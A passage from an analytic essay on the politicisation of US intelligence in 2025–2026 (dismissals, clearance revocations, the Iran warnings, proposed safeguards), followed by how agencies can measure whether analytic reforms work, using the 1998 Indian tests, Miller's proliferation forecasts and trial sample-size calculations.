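These inquiries could not rule out indirect pressure, as critics say, but there are two reasons to doubt that pressure was the main cause of the error. The French and German services also thought Iraq probably had banned weapons, although their governments opposed the war. And officials pressed the CIA at least as hard to find an alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda, yet the agency never endorsed one. Pressure probably did the most harm where analysts already partly agreed with officials, by giving them less reason to check weak sources such as Curveball.

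### Dismissals and revoked clearances, 2025 and 2026

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the security clearances of 51 former intelligence officers. They had signed a 2020 letter suggesting that emails from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son might be part of a Russian operation.

That month, the White House also asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government was directing the criminal gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. Curlee, then on the National Security Council staff, passed on the question. In March, Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to speed up deportations, on the grounds that the government was directing the gang. The council concluded in April that it probably was not. According to Curlee, Joe Kent then pressed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, to "rethink" the finding. Kent was chief of staff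 to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence. The New York Times later published emails in which Kent asked for the document to be rewritten so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or Trump.

ODNI released the assessment in early May after an open records request. On 13 May, Gabbard dismissed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who has since co-written the Hoover Institution's paper on technological surprise. Gabbard's office said that both had opposed Trump but gave no examples (ABC News, *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials*). An unnamed official later told Reuters, also without evidence, that the two had created a "toxic work environment" and had a history of politicising intelligence (Daily Sabah, *Intelligence feud erupts between CIA, ODNI*). At the time, Lillis (2025) thought it unclear whether the assessment had led to the dismissals (*Gabbard fires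 two senior intelligence officials focused on assessing threats to US*). Kent's emails make a link likely but do not prove what Gabbard intended.

In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed Jeffrey Kruse as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. In June the agency had written a preliminary, low-confidence assessment that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only months, while Trump was saying they had "obliterated" it. The Pentagon gave no detailed public explanation for the dismissal, but Curlee attributes it to the assessment.

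On 19 August 2025, Gabbard announced on X that she had revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, whom she accused of politicising or leaking intelligence. She offered no proof, and her announcement exposed a CIA officer working undercover abroad, according to Daily Sabah. One of the 37 was Vinh Nguyen, the first chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, who had worked on the 2017 assessment of Russian election interference (TRT World's *Gabbard revokes 37 security clearances over Obama-era Russia intel report*). Losing an expert like him over an old dispute about Russia harms agencies that struggle to hire people who understand AI. Another, Harry Hannah, had worked in intelligence for 41 years and learned of the decision from a friend's email. A year later, Hannah (2026) wrote in *Purged by Tweet* that nobody had told him what he was supposed to have done.

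Gabbard's task force on politicisation, the Director's Initiatives Group, began in April 2025. It also worked on declassifying files about President Kennedy's assassination and investigated voting machines and the origins of COVID-19. The CIA complained that the group bypassed the normal rules for sharing and declassifying secrets, and ODNI complained that the CIA was withholding material. Both complaints may be justified. In May 2026, a CIA officer who had worked for the group told a Senate panel that the agency had blocked its access to intelligence on COVID-19, and an inspector general is now investigating. Gabbard had closed the group by February 2026, but the CIA continued to stay out of many of the council's assessments after that. The CIA says it still "participates fully" in the council's process.

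Nobody can measure how much these events have changed what analysts write. Two former officials and one current official told Reuters that some analysts now avoid contradicting the White House, but did not say on which subjects (The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’*). This is weak evidence of how common self-censorship is, though stronger evidence would be hard to get from people who are afraid to speak.

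### The warnings about Iran

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran then struck American bases and civilian targets in several Gulf states and stopped almost all shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. In mid-March, Trump said nobody had expected the strikes on the Gulf states. But NDTV's *Trump Claims Surprise Over Iran Retaliation Against Gulf Allies Despite Warning* reports that a US official and two other sources told Reuters he had heard about this danger before the war, and that others said he also knew Iran would probably try to close the strait. One source said retaliation was not "a guarantee" but was on the list of possible outcomes.

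The Wall Street Journal reported in August that Gabbard herself had warned Trump that killing Iran's supreme leader would probably bring a more hard-line successor to power and lead to the closure of the strait. When others raised munitions shortages, Trump reportedly replied that the military could handle any problems (account summarised in Güngör, 2026, *Trump ignored top-level warnings before launching Iran war*). In response, the White House called the war a success that had badly damaged Iran's military and nuclear facilities (The Daily Beast, *Secret Oval Office Warning That Trump Ignored Is Leaked*).

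People who leak after a war goes badly have a reason to make their own role look better. If their account is right, though, the analysis reached the president and he overruled it. A president is entitled to do that, and it differs from making analysts change their answer. Curlee suggests that the White House was caught out because it had "shut out, punished, or ignored" analysis, and "ignored" fits this case best. The clearer sign of politicisation is that the administration justified the war with claims US intelligence did not support, such as the claim that Iran would soon have a missile able to reach the United States.

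### The administration's case

Trump and his officials say they are removing politics from the agencies. Their best evidence concerns the 2017 assessment of Russian interference. A review ordered by the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, found that managers had rushed the work and kept too much of the evidence from other analysts. It also found that they had included the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified allegations about Trump, over the objections of senior analysts. Curlee accepts that these were real problems, but replies that a bipartisan Senate inquiry had upheld the assessment and that correcting it did not require a criminal investigation of John Brennan, who ran the CIA when it was written.

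Evidence also suggests that analysts' own politics affected their work. Cobb County Courier's *Why Americans need well-informed national security decisions* cites an investigation which found that intelligence staff at many levels made political value judgements during Trump's first term. Barry Zulauf, then the agencies' ombudsman for analysis, told Congress in January 2021 that some China analysts had been reluctant to put their work forward because they disagreed with the administration's policies. He also found that political appointees had changed analysis about Russia.

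Greenway (2024) argues in *Reforming the President's Daily Brief and Restoring Accountability*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that universities teach analysts to see the world from the left, and that agencies reward them for getting articles into the president's daily summary instead of for being right. The point about rewards is a good one, and recording how often analysts are right would help. The evidence of left-wing bias is much weaker. Greenway's examples of failure include the prediction that Kyiv would fall within days and the failure to foresee the Arab Spring, which do not obviously favour either American party. Showing bias would require evidence that analysts' errors on politically charged subjects mostly favour one side.

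The administration has not applied its standard of objectivity evenly. The CIA withdrew 19 finished reports, on subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism, because Ratcliffe said they were not objective. In July 2026 the White House released a CIA note to support Trump's claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election. According to Curlee, the note had no date, no named office and no description of its sources. A dissent published in 2021 already gave Trump some support, because the national intelligence officer for cyber thought China had taken some steps against his re-election. The White House could fairly have cited that dissent alongside the majority's view.

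Curlee says that the White House fired her in 2025 because she is transgender, so she has a personal grievance as well as direct knowledge. Her central argument is that analysts who see colleagues lose their livelihoods over old judgements will be more careful about new ones, even if nobody orders them to be. This argument does not depend on her own case. The administration could have corrected the faults it found by publishing the evidence and changing the rules for future reports.

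### Safeguards and their weak points

US law has required intelligence to be independent of political considerations since 2004, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* noted in June 2025 that the administration had reshaped the agencies without changing any related law. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for 2027 would go further and write detailed analytic standards into law. Most reports would need a section explaining their sources, uncertainties and alternatives, but anything written for the President's Daily Brief would be exempt. The exemption keeps the brief short, but it applies where the temptation to please the president is greatest. The standards would also do little to stop a director from suppressing a report. Curlee wants Congress to require a written reason whenever a director withdraws or substantially revises a report, to send that reason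 to the intelligence committees, and to preserve any dissents. This would be the most useful addition to the bill because it would let others check decisions that are otherwise hidden.

An ombudsman gives analysts somewhere to complain outside their chain of command. But the US ombudsman works inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and Curlee compares this to a complaint box held by the perpetrator. She proposes giving the ombudsman the protections of an inspector general, including notice to Congress before removal. Those protections did not stop Trump from dismissing about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

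Recorded dissents let readers see that a judgement is disputed. The assessment of Tren de Aragua noted that FBI analysts thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members to migrate, which was the strongest evidence for the White House's view. But dissents help only readers who can see them, and the public version of the Iraq estimate, released in October 2002, left out most of the disagreements in the secret one. Dissents also give a leader a choice of answers. Greenway wants to replace the daily brief with several competing series of reports, which would make it harder to slant them all. Morgan Muir, a former deputy director of national intelligence, fears that "everybody can pick their own lily pad to listen to". Competing reports would be safer if each had to state where the others disagreed.

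Legislators can compare what a president says with what analysts told him if they receive and read the reports. Gabbard's office briefly stopped sending intelligence reports to Congress after the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and again after American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, according to The Straits Times. Her team accused lawmakers of leaking. Her office also stopped briefing lawmakers on election threats in 2025, but her successor, Jay Clayton, has resumed those briefings. Congress could depend less on the director by requiring agencies to send joint assessments to the committees and the White House at the same time. Members would also have to read them. In 2002, by most accounts, only a handful of senators read the full Iraq estimate before voting on the war.

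Fixed terms make removing someone more awkward but do not prevent it. The FBI's director has a ten-year term, and Trump dismissed James Comey less than four years into his. Butler suggested that the chair of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee should be a senior person who is beyond influence, and so probably in their last post, with no promotion to hope for. In the United States, though, a clearance remains valuable after retirement because many former officials work for contractors. Whistleblowers who lose their clearances can appeal to a panel, but the head of the agency can ignore its advice. Curlee would make the panel's decisions binding and ban bulk revocations. Such a ban would have required Gabbard to make a case against each of the 37 people whose clearances she revoked.

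Publication exposes selective use of intelligence better than anything else, as the Venezuelan case showed. But analysts who expect to see their words in the news may write more cautiously, and a White House can release only what suits it. Curlee would require every released document to show its date and the office that wrote it. Congress could also require anyone who releases raw reports to release the agencies' latest joint judgement on the subject with them, including its dissents, as far as secrecy allows.

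Curlee doubts that any reform could restrain an administration willing to bend the law. These safeguards would mainly slow the pressure and make it more visible, which helps only if Congress, the courts or voters respond.

### When the question is about technology

An estimate of foreign technology can decide whether a company makes billions of dollars. Suppose an export licence for advanced chips would bring a firm $5 billion in profit, and officials will refuse it if analysts find that the chips would probably reach China's armed forces. Spending $10 million on experts to dispute that finding would pay for itself if it raised the chance of approval by 0.2 percentage points. The firm may also have the best information, so analysts cannot ignore it. Some analysts may hope to work for the firm later, at several times their present salary.

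Governments that want to stay ahead of a rival prefer some findings to others. A finding that China is far behind in AI weakens the argument for spending more and regulating less, while a finding that it is ahead suggests that present policy has failed. The most convenient finding is often that the rival is close behind. That may be true, but analysts should notice when it is also what everyone wants to hear. Clayton also chairs the White House group on AI, which puts one person in charge of both the policy and the analysis that might show it to be mistaken. There is no public evidence that this has affected any judgement.

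A similar dispute followed a 1995 National Intelligence Estimate, which judged that no new country would have a long-range missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states within 15 years. This suited President Clinton, who opposed early national missile defence. Republicans in Congress wanted it and accused the analysts of helping him. A panel led by Robert Gates criticised the analysis but found no politicisation. In 1998, a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld warned that North Korea or Iran could build such a missile within about five years of deciding to. The agencies then gave more weight to what countries could do than they had before, and less to what they probably would do. North Korea first tested a missile with that range in 2017, so the original forecast was correct. There is reason to check a judgement that pleases the president, but the fact that it pleases him is not evidence that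 analysts distorted it.

The change after 1998 also shows how pressure can work through definitions. An AI model may be a year behind on one test and level on another, so an official who cannot change the results can still ask for a different test. Analysts should therefore write down which measures they will use before they see the results, and report the results for all of them. Companies could submit written corrections of factual errors in a draft without seeing its conclusion. Analysts who are discussing a job with a company should tell their managers and hand any cases involving that company to someone else.

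## Checking whether a reform worked

Agencies should decide before a reform how they will measure its success, but they seldom do. More often, a disaster leads to an inquiry, the agencies adopt its recommendations, and nobody checks whether their judgements improve. The American reform of 2004 covered every agency at once, so there was no unreformed agency for comparison.

### Why famous failures mislead

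Inquiries study failures, so they rarely find out how often the same reasoning succeeded. Suppose analysts make 200 important judgements and 20 prove wrong. An inquiry finds that 16 of the 20 rested on the assumption that a foreign government would keep to its past policy, and tells analysts to stop assuming this. But if 144 of the 180 correct judgements rested on the same assumption, analysts who relied on it were right in 144 of 160 cases, or 90% of the time, as often as those who did not.

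A panel that the CIA's director set up in 1983 studied the judgements that came before major surprises. It blamed the worst judgements on analysts who forecast a single outcome and expected things to continue as before. But almost any forecast that precedes a surprise will have assumed continuity. In *The Limits of Prediction* (2019), the CIA analyst Bobby W. notes that analysts do well when they project existing trends. He thinks inquiries wrongly suggest that a little more information or coordination would have produced the right answer.

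Investigators also know how events turned out. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which people read about little-known events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who knew the outcome thought it had been more likely than others did, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew.

Successes are harder to study because harm that analysts help prevent leaves little evidence. When American protests persuaded India to call off a nuclear test in 1995, no public commission examined what the analysts had done right. Good Authority points out that legislative inquiries and news investigations expose failures but reveal little about how well agencies usually perform.

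Reviewing everything an agency wrote avoids this bias but can overlook events the agency missed. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions and found that 25 had proved correct and only three were wrong (Riehle, 2025, *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*). But the reviewers admitted that the committee had completely missed the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and the North Korean invasion of 1950, and that it had worded some judgements so loosely that they could hardly be wrong. A fair review therefore needs a list of important events compiled without looking at the agency's reports.

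### The Indian nuclear tests of 1998

India tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and American intelligence agencies gave no warning. Indian engineers had learned to hide their work from satellites. According to Clark (2021), they also used code words on the radio, such as "Taj Mahal" for one shaft, and scientists travelled to the site under false identities.

Concealment was only part of the explanation. The Hindu nationalist BJP had promised in its election manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", and it took office in March. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) describes a CIA paper of 13 April on the new government that hardly mentioned nuclear weapons and suggested that no change of policy was imminent. American officials raised the subject with Indian leaders that spring. The Indians replied that they were reviewing their policy and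 would probably do nothing hasty, according to *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998).

The CIA's director, George Tenet, gave David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, ten days to find out what had gone wrong. Jeremiah told reporters that American analysts and officials had expected Indian politicians to behave like Western ones and drop a risky promise once in office. The BJP's previous government had lasted only 13 days, which gave it a reason to act quickly this time. Jeremiah also found that satellites were collecting far more images than analysts could examine.

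His review shows how much hindsight helps. He assigned ten analysts for about five days, and they could piece together signs that something might be happening. Before the tests, one analyst regularly did that job. Similar activity had gone on at the site for much of the decade, and the analyst would have had to notice that the last few days were unusual.

Tenet accepted all of Jeremiah's recommendations the day they became public, before anyone could have tested them, though an agency could have tested several later.

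| Advice | A possible test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Consult outside experts on the country | Have experts and analysts record probabilities separately, then compare their Brier scores | Few outsiders can see the secret evidence |
| Seek contrary views at turning points, such as a change of government | Record the analysts' probabilities before and after each challenge | Any one country has few turning points |
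| Give analysts more time and better tools for reading images | Mix in old images of known test preparations and count how many the analysts find | The next country may prepare differently |
| Put one manager in charge of collection across the agencies | Measure the time from an analyst's request to a useful report | There is no second system to compare it with |

Outside experts are not always better. After the 1998 election, a respected scholar quoted by Best wrongly judged that the BJP was unlikely to antagonise the United States by going openly nuclear. This is only one example, but an agency that plans to rely on outsiders should check how often they are right.

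Some of this advice was also old. Richelson finds the explanations for the 1998 failure strikingly similar to those that followed India's first test, in 1974. Reviewers then blamed the low priority of the subject and poor communication between agencies, and by January 1975 the agencies had listed at least nine actions in response. The list was evidence of activity, but not of better warnings. In 2005 the WMD Commission complained that earlier inquiries, including Jeremiah's, had identified many of the same obstacles "again and again". The agencies may never have fixed them, but some may also be present whenever busy people judge uncertain evidence, including when they judge it correctly.

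### Nuclear forecasts that improved

The best evidence of real improvement comes from Miller (2021). *Learning to Predict Proliferation* examines close to 200 American judgements, from seven years between 1957 and 1966, about whether foreign countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the series began in June 1957, when US intelligence faced pressure to study which "fourth" countries might follow the three existing nuclear powers.

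Close to 80% of the judgements that Miller could check were correct overall, but accuracy changed sharply over time. The table uses counts from his *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*.

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements he could check | 43 | 156 |
| Correct overall | 49% | 87% |
| Correct when analysts expected a country to seek weapons | 44% of 32 | 84% of 51 |
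| Correct when analysts expected restraint | 64% of 11 | 88% of 105 |

In 1957 and 1958, the analysts did worse than if they had predicted restraint every time, which would have been right in 58% of cases. In the 1960s, they did much better than that rule, which would have been right in 64% of cases.

The analysts improved by raising fewer false alarms. In both periods, they recognised a little over three-quarters of the cases in which a country did seek weapons. In the other cases, they raised a false alarm 72% of the time in the 1950s but only 8% of the time in the 1960s. McClelland's d′, which measures the ability to tell threats from harmless situations, therefore rose from about 0.2, close to guessing, to about 2.1. If the analysts had only become more reluctant to raise an alarm, they would also have missed more of the real cases.

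Miller credits the improvement to learning from early failures, and he tests five other explanations. President Kennedy's greater concern than Eisenhower's about the spread of nuclear weapons does not explain it, because Kennedy took office in January 1961 and 92% of the 1960 judgements were already correct. International agreements may have made countries' plans clearer, but they are an unlikely cause because the most important one of the period, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, came only in 1963. Better staff are also an unlikely cause, since the board that supervised the estimates still had eight of its 13 members from 1957 in both 1958 and 1960, while accuracy rose from 56% to 92%. Miller has no such data on junior analysts, who may have mattered more.

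Satellites are also an unlikely explanation for the improvement. The Corona programme returned its first photographs only in August 1960, and its nuclear targets were countries such as China and India, whereas the estimates improved for Japan and for American allies in Europe. The share of judgements too vague to check fell slightly, from 25% to 21%, so the analysts probably didn't improve their record by making fewer clear predictions.

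Analysts had wrongly suspected seven of the countries, including Japan, Sweden and West Germany, at least twice in the 1950s. They judged the same seven much more accurately in the 1960s, so the improvement was not simply due to easier cases. It also lasted, since 89% of the judgements in a similar estimate from 1974 were correct.

Most of the improvement was for countries the agencies had identified as intelligence targets in 1958. After allowing for other differences, Miller finds that accuracy rose by about 70 percentage points for the targets and 14 for the rest. This fits his explanation, because the agencies were working hardest on the targets. But the targets started with an average Brier score of 0.520, far worse than answering 50% to every question, so they had the most room to improve and some recovery was likely whatever the agencies did.

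The agencies also reviewed whether their past estimates had held up, which could have helped them learn. They completed nearly 150 of these reviews between 1955 and about 1962, including a 1960 review of the 1958 estimate on nuclear weapons. The reviews did not produce an overall accuracy score. Abbot Smith, Sherman Kent's former deputy, admitted that when people asked how accurate the estimates were, his answer was "usually vague and unconvincing" (Smith, in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*). He thought a full count would mean checking about 25,000 judgements. But a random sample of 400 would have given the overall accuracy to within about five percentage points.

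Miller's evidence is persuasive but weaker than the number of judgements suggests. All the poor results come from two years, and many judgements concern the same few countries, with 20 each on Japan and West Germany. Analysts could have corrected several judgements by changing their minds once about West Germany.

### Whether analysts overpredict

*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) concluded that most projections since the start of the Cold War had overestimated how far nuclear weapons would spread, especially those from independent experts. But Alex Bollfrass, who compared American, British and German intelligence on nuclear programmes, reported in Good Authority in 2018 that since the 1960s agencies had underestimated programmes ten times as often as they had overestimated them.

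These findings conflict less than they seem to, because forecasters can overestimate how many countries will want the bomb and still underestimate how far a particular programme has got. The main type of error also changed over time. By Miller's counts, analysts raised 18 false alarms and missed four real cases in 1957 and 1958, but raised eight false alarms and missed 13 real cases from 1960 to 1966. A reform meant to make analysts less alarmist would have been sensible in 1958 but might have done harm a few years later.

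*Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, found that a minority were clear overestimates and that more information about a country's intentions did not always make assessments more accurate. A reform that only increases collection could therefore fail to improve accuracy.

### Designing a fair trial

Agencies can test a reform themselves by running the old and new methods side by side. Two similar teams separately forecast the answer to each question, and a coin toss decides which team uses the new method. If managers chose instead, they might give the new method to their keenest analysts or try it on the easiest questions.

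This works for a method that analysts can use on one question but not on the next, such as a checklist or an AI forecast. Analysts cannot set aside what they learned in a training course, so an agency testing one should choose at random which analysts take it first and train the others after the trial.

Before the first forecast, the agency should write down the questions, the main measure of accuracy, the end date and the smallest improvement that would justify the reform's cost. Otherwise, someone could pick whichever result makes the reform look good. If an agency tests a reform that has no effect on ten unrelated measures, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. The people who judge how each question turned out should not know which method produced which forecast.

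The number of questions depends on how small an improvement the agency wants to detect. If d is that improvement in the Brier score, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two teams' scores on the same question, the agency needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

The figure 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of size d if it is real. With s = 0.25 and d = 0.03,

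n = 7.84 × 0.0625 ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 544

| Improvement in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | 136 |
| 0.03 | 544 |
| 0.02 | 1,225 |
| 0.01 | 4,900 |

Halving the improvement quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. Friedman's two minutes of training improved officials' scores by 0.017, which would take about 1,700 questions to detect in a trial like this. He could detect it because his officials made more than 63,000 judgements. An improvement of 0.03 would also be large for an office that already scores well. The Canadian analysts' average score was 0.074, so they would have had to cut it by about 40%.

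The Canadian division made about 340 suitable forecasts a year, so with two teams answering every question, it would have needed about 19 months to reach 544. Giving each question to only one team would save work but require more questions, because some questions are harder than others. If the individual scores also had a standard deviation of 0.25, the trial would need about 2,200 questions.

Forecasts about the same crisis tend to be right or wrong together, which also increases the number of questions needed. If the questions came in groups of eight, with a correlation of 0.2 between the score differences within each group, the agency would need 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4 times as many, or about 1,300. A single office would take almost four years to collect them, so several agencies or allied governments could pool their questions.

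A new office or a change in the chain of command is harder to test, because a government cannot use it for one question and not the next. It can still introduce the change in a few agencies or regional teams at a time, in random order, and compare them with those still waiting. It should also check that people are using the new method. Riehle revived a programme for grading reports when he managed counterintelligence analysis at the Pentagon in 2011 and 2012, but it did not last long after he left.

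### From better scores to fewer harms

Even a successful trial would not show that wars had become rarer. Suppose two major wars begin per decade and a reform halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, researchers would need about 235 years of records before the reform and another 235 after it, and nothing else that affects war could change during that time. Catastrophes caused by new technologies are rarer still, so detecting a similar reduction in them would take even longer.

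More accurate intelligence may also fail to prevent the event it predicts. Jeremiah said he did not think the United States could have talked India out of the 1998 tests even with proper intelligence, but he thought the earlier warning had probably averted a test in 1995 or 1996.

An agency can still check the steps between detecting a danger and avoiding harm. Riehle describes three ways agencies judge their reports: whether the analysts followed the rules of good analysis, whether they were right, and whether a decision maker acted. ODNI's graders leave out accuracy because it is hard to determine. The number of reports is weak evidence that a reform worked, since an agency can write more of them without changing any decisions.

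It would be more convincing to show intermediate results, such as more warnings arriving early enough for the response they are meant to prompt, or warnings changing decisions. An agency can test whether decisions change by asking officials to write down their plans before and after reading an assessment. A changed decision is a success only if the judgement behind it was sound, since false reports can also get a quick response, as the one about the Chinese ship did in 2026.

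Reviewers can also study past decisions. A two-year project led by Sokolski brought together more than 50 officials, intelligence officers and scholars to examine eight cases involving nuclear weapons or rockets. They asked when intelligence had prompted governments to act against the spread of these weapons, and why it had failed to in other cases. Including cases where governments did not act makes it easier to see what was different when they did.

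The last step is to check whether the action did what officials intended, such as stopping a shipment, postponing a test or getting inspectors into a site. For some technologies, a government can measure this without waiting for an attack. For example, if a warning leads it to require companies to check orders for synthetic DNA, it can test them before and after the rule takes effect by sending harmless orders that should look suspicious and counting how many they stop.
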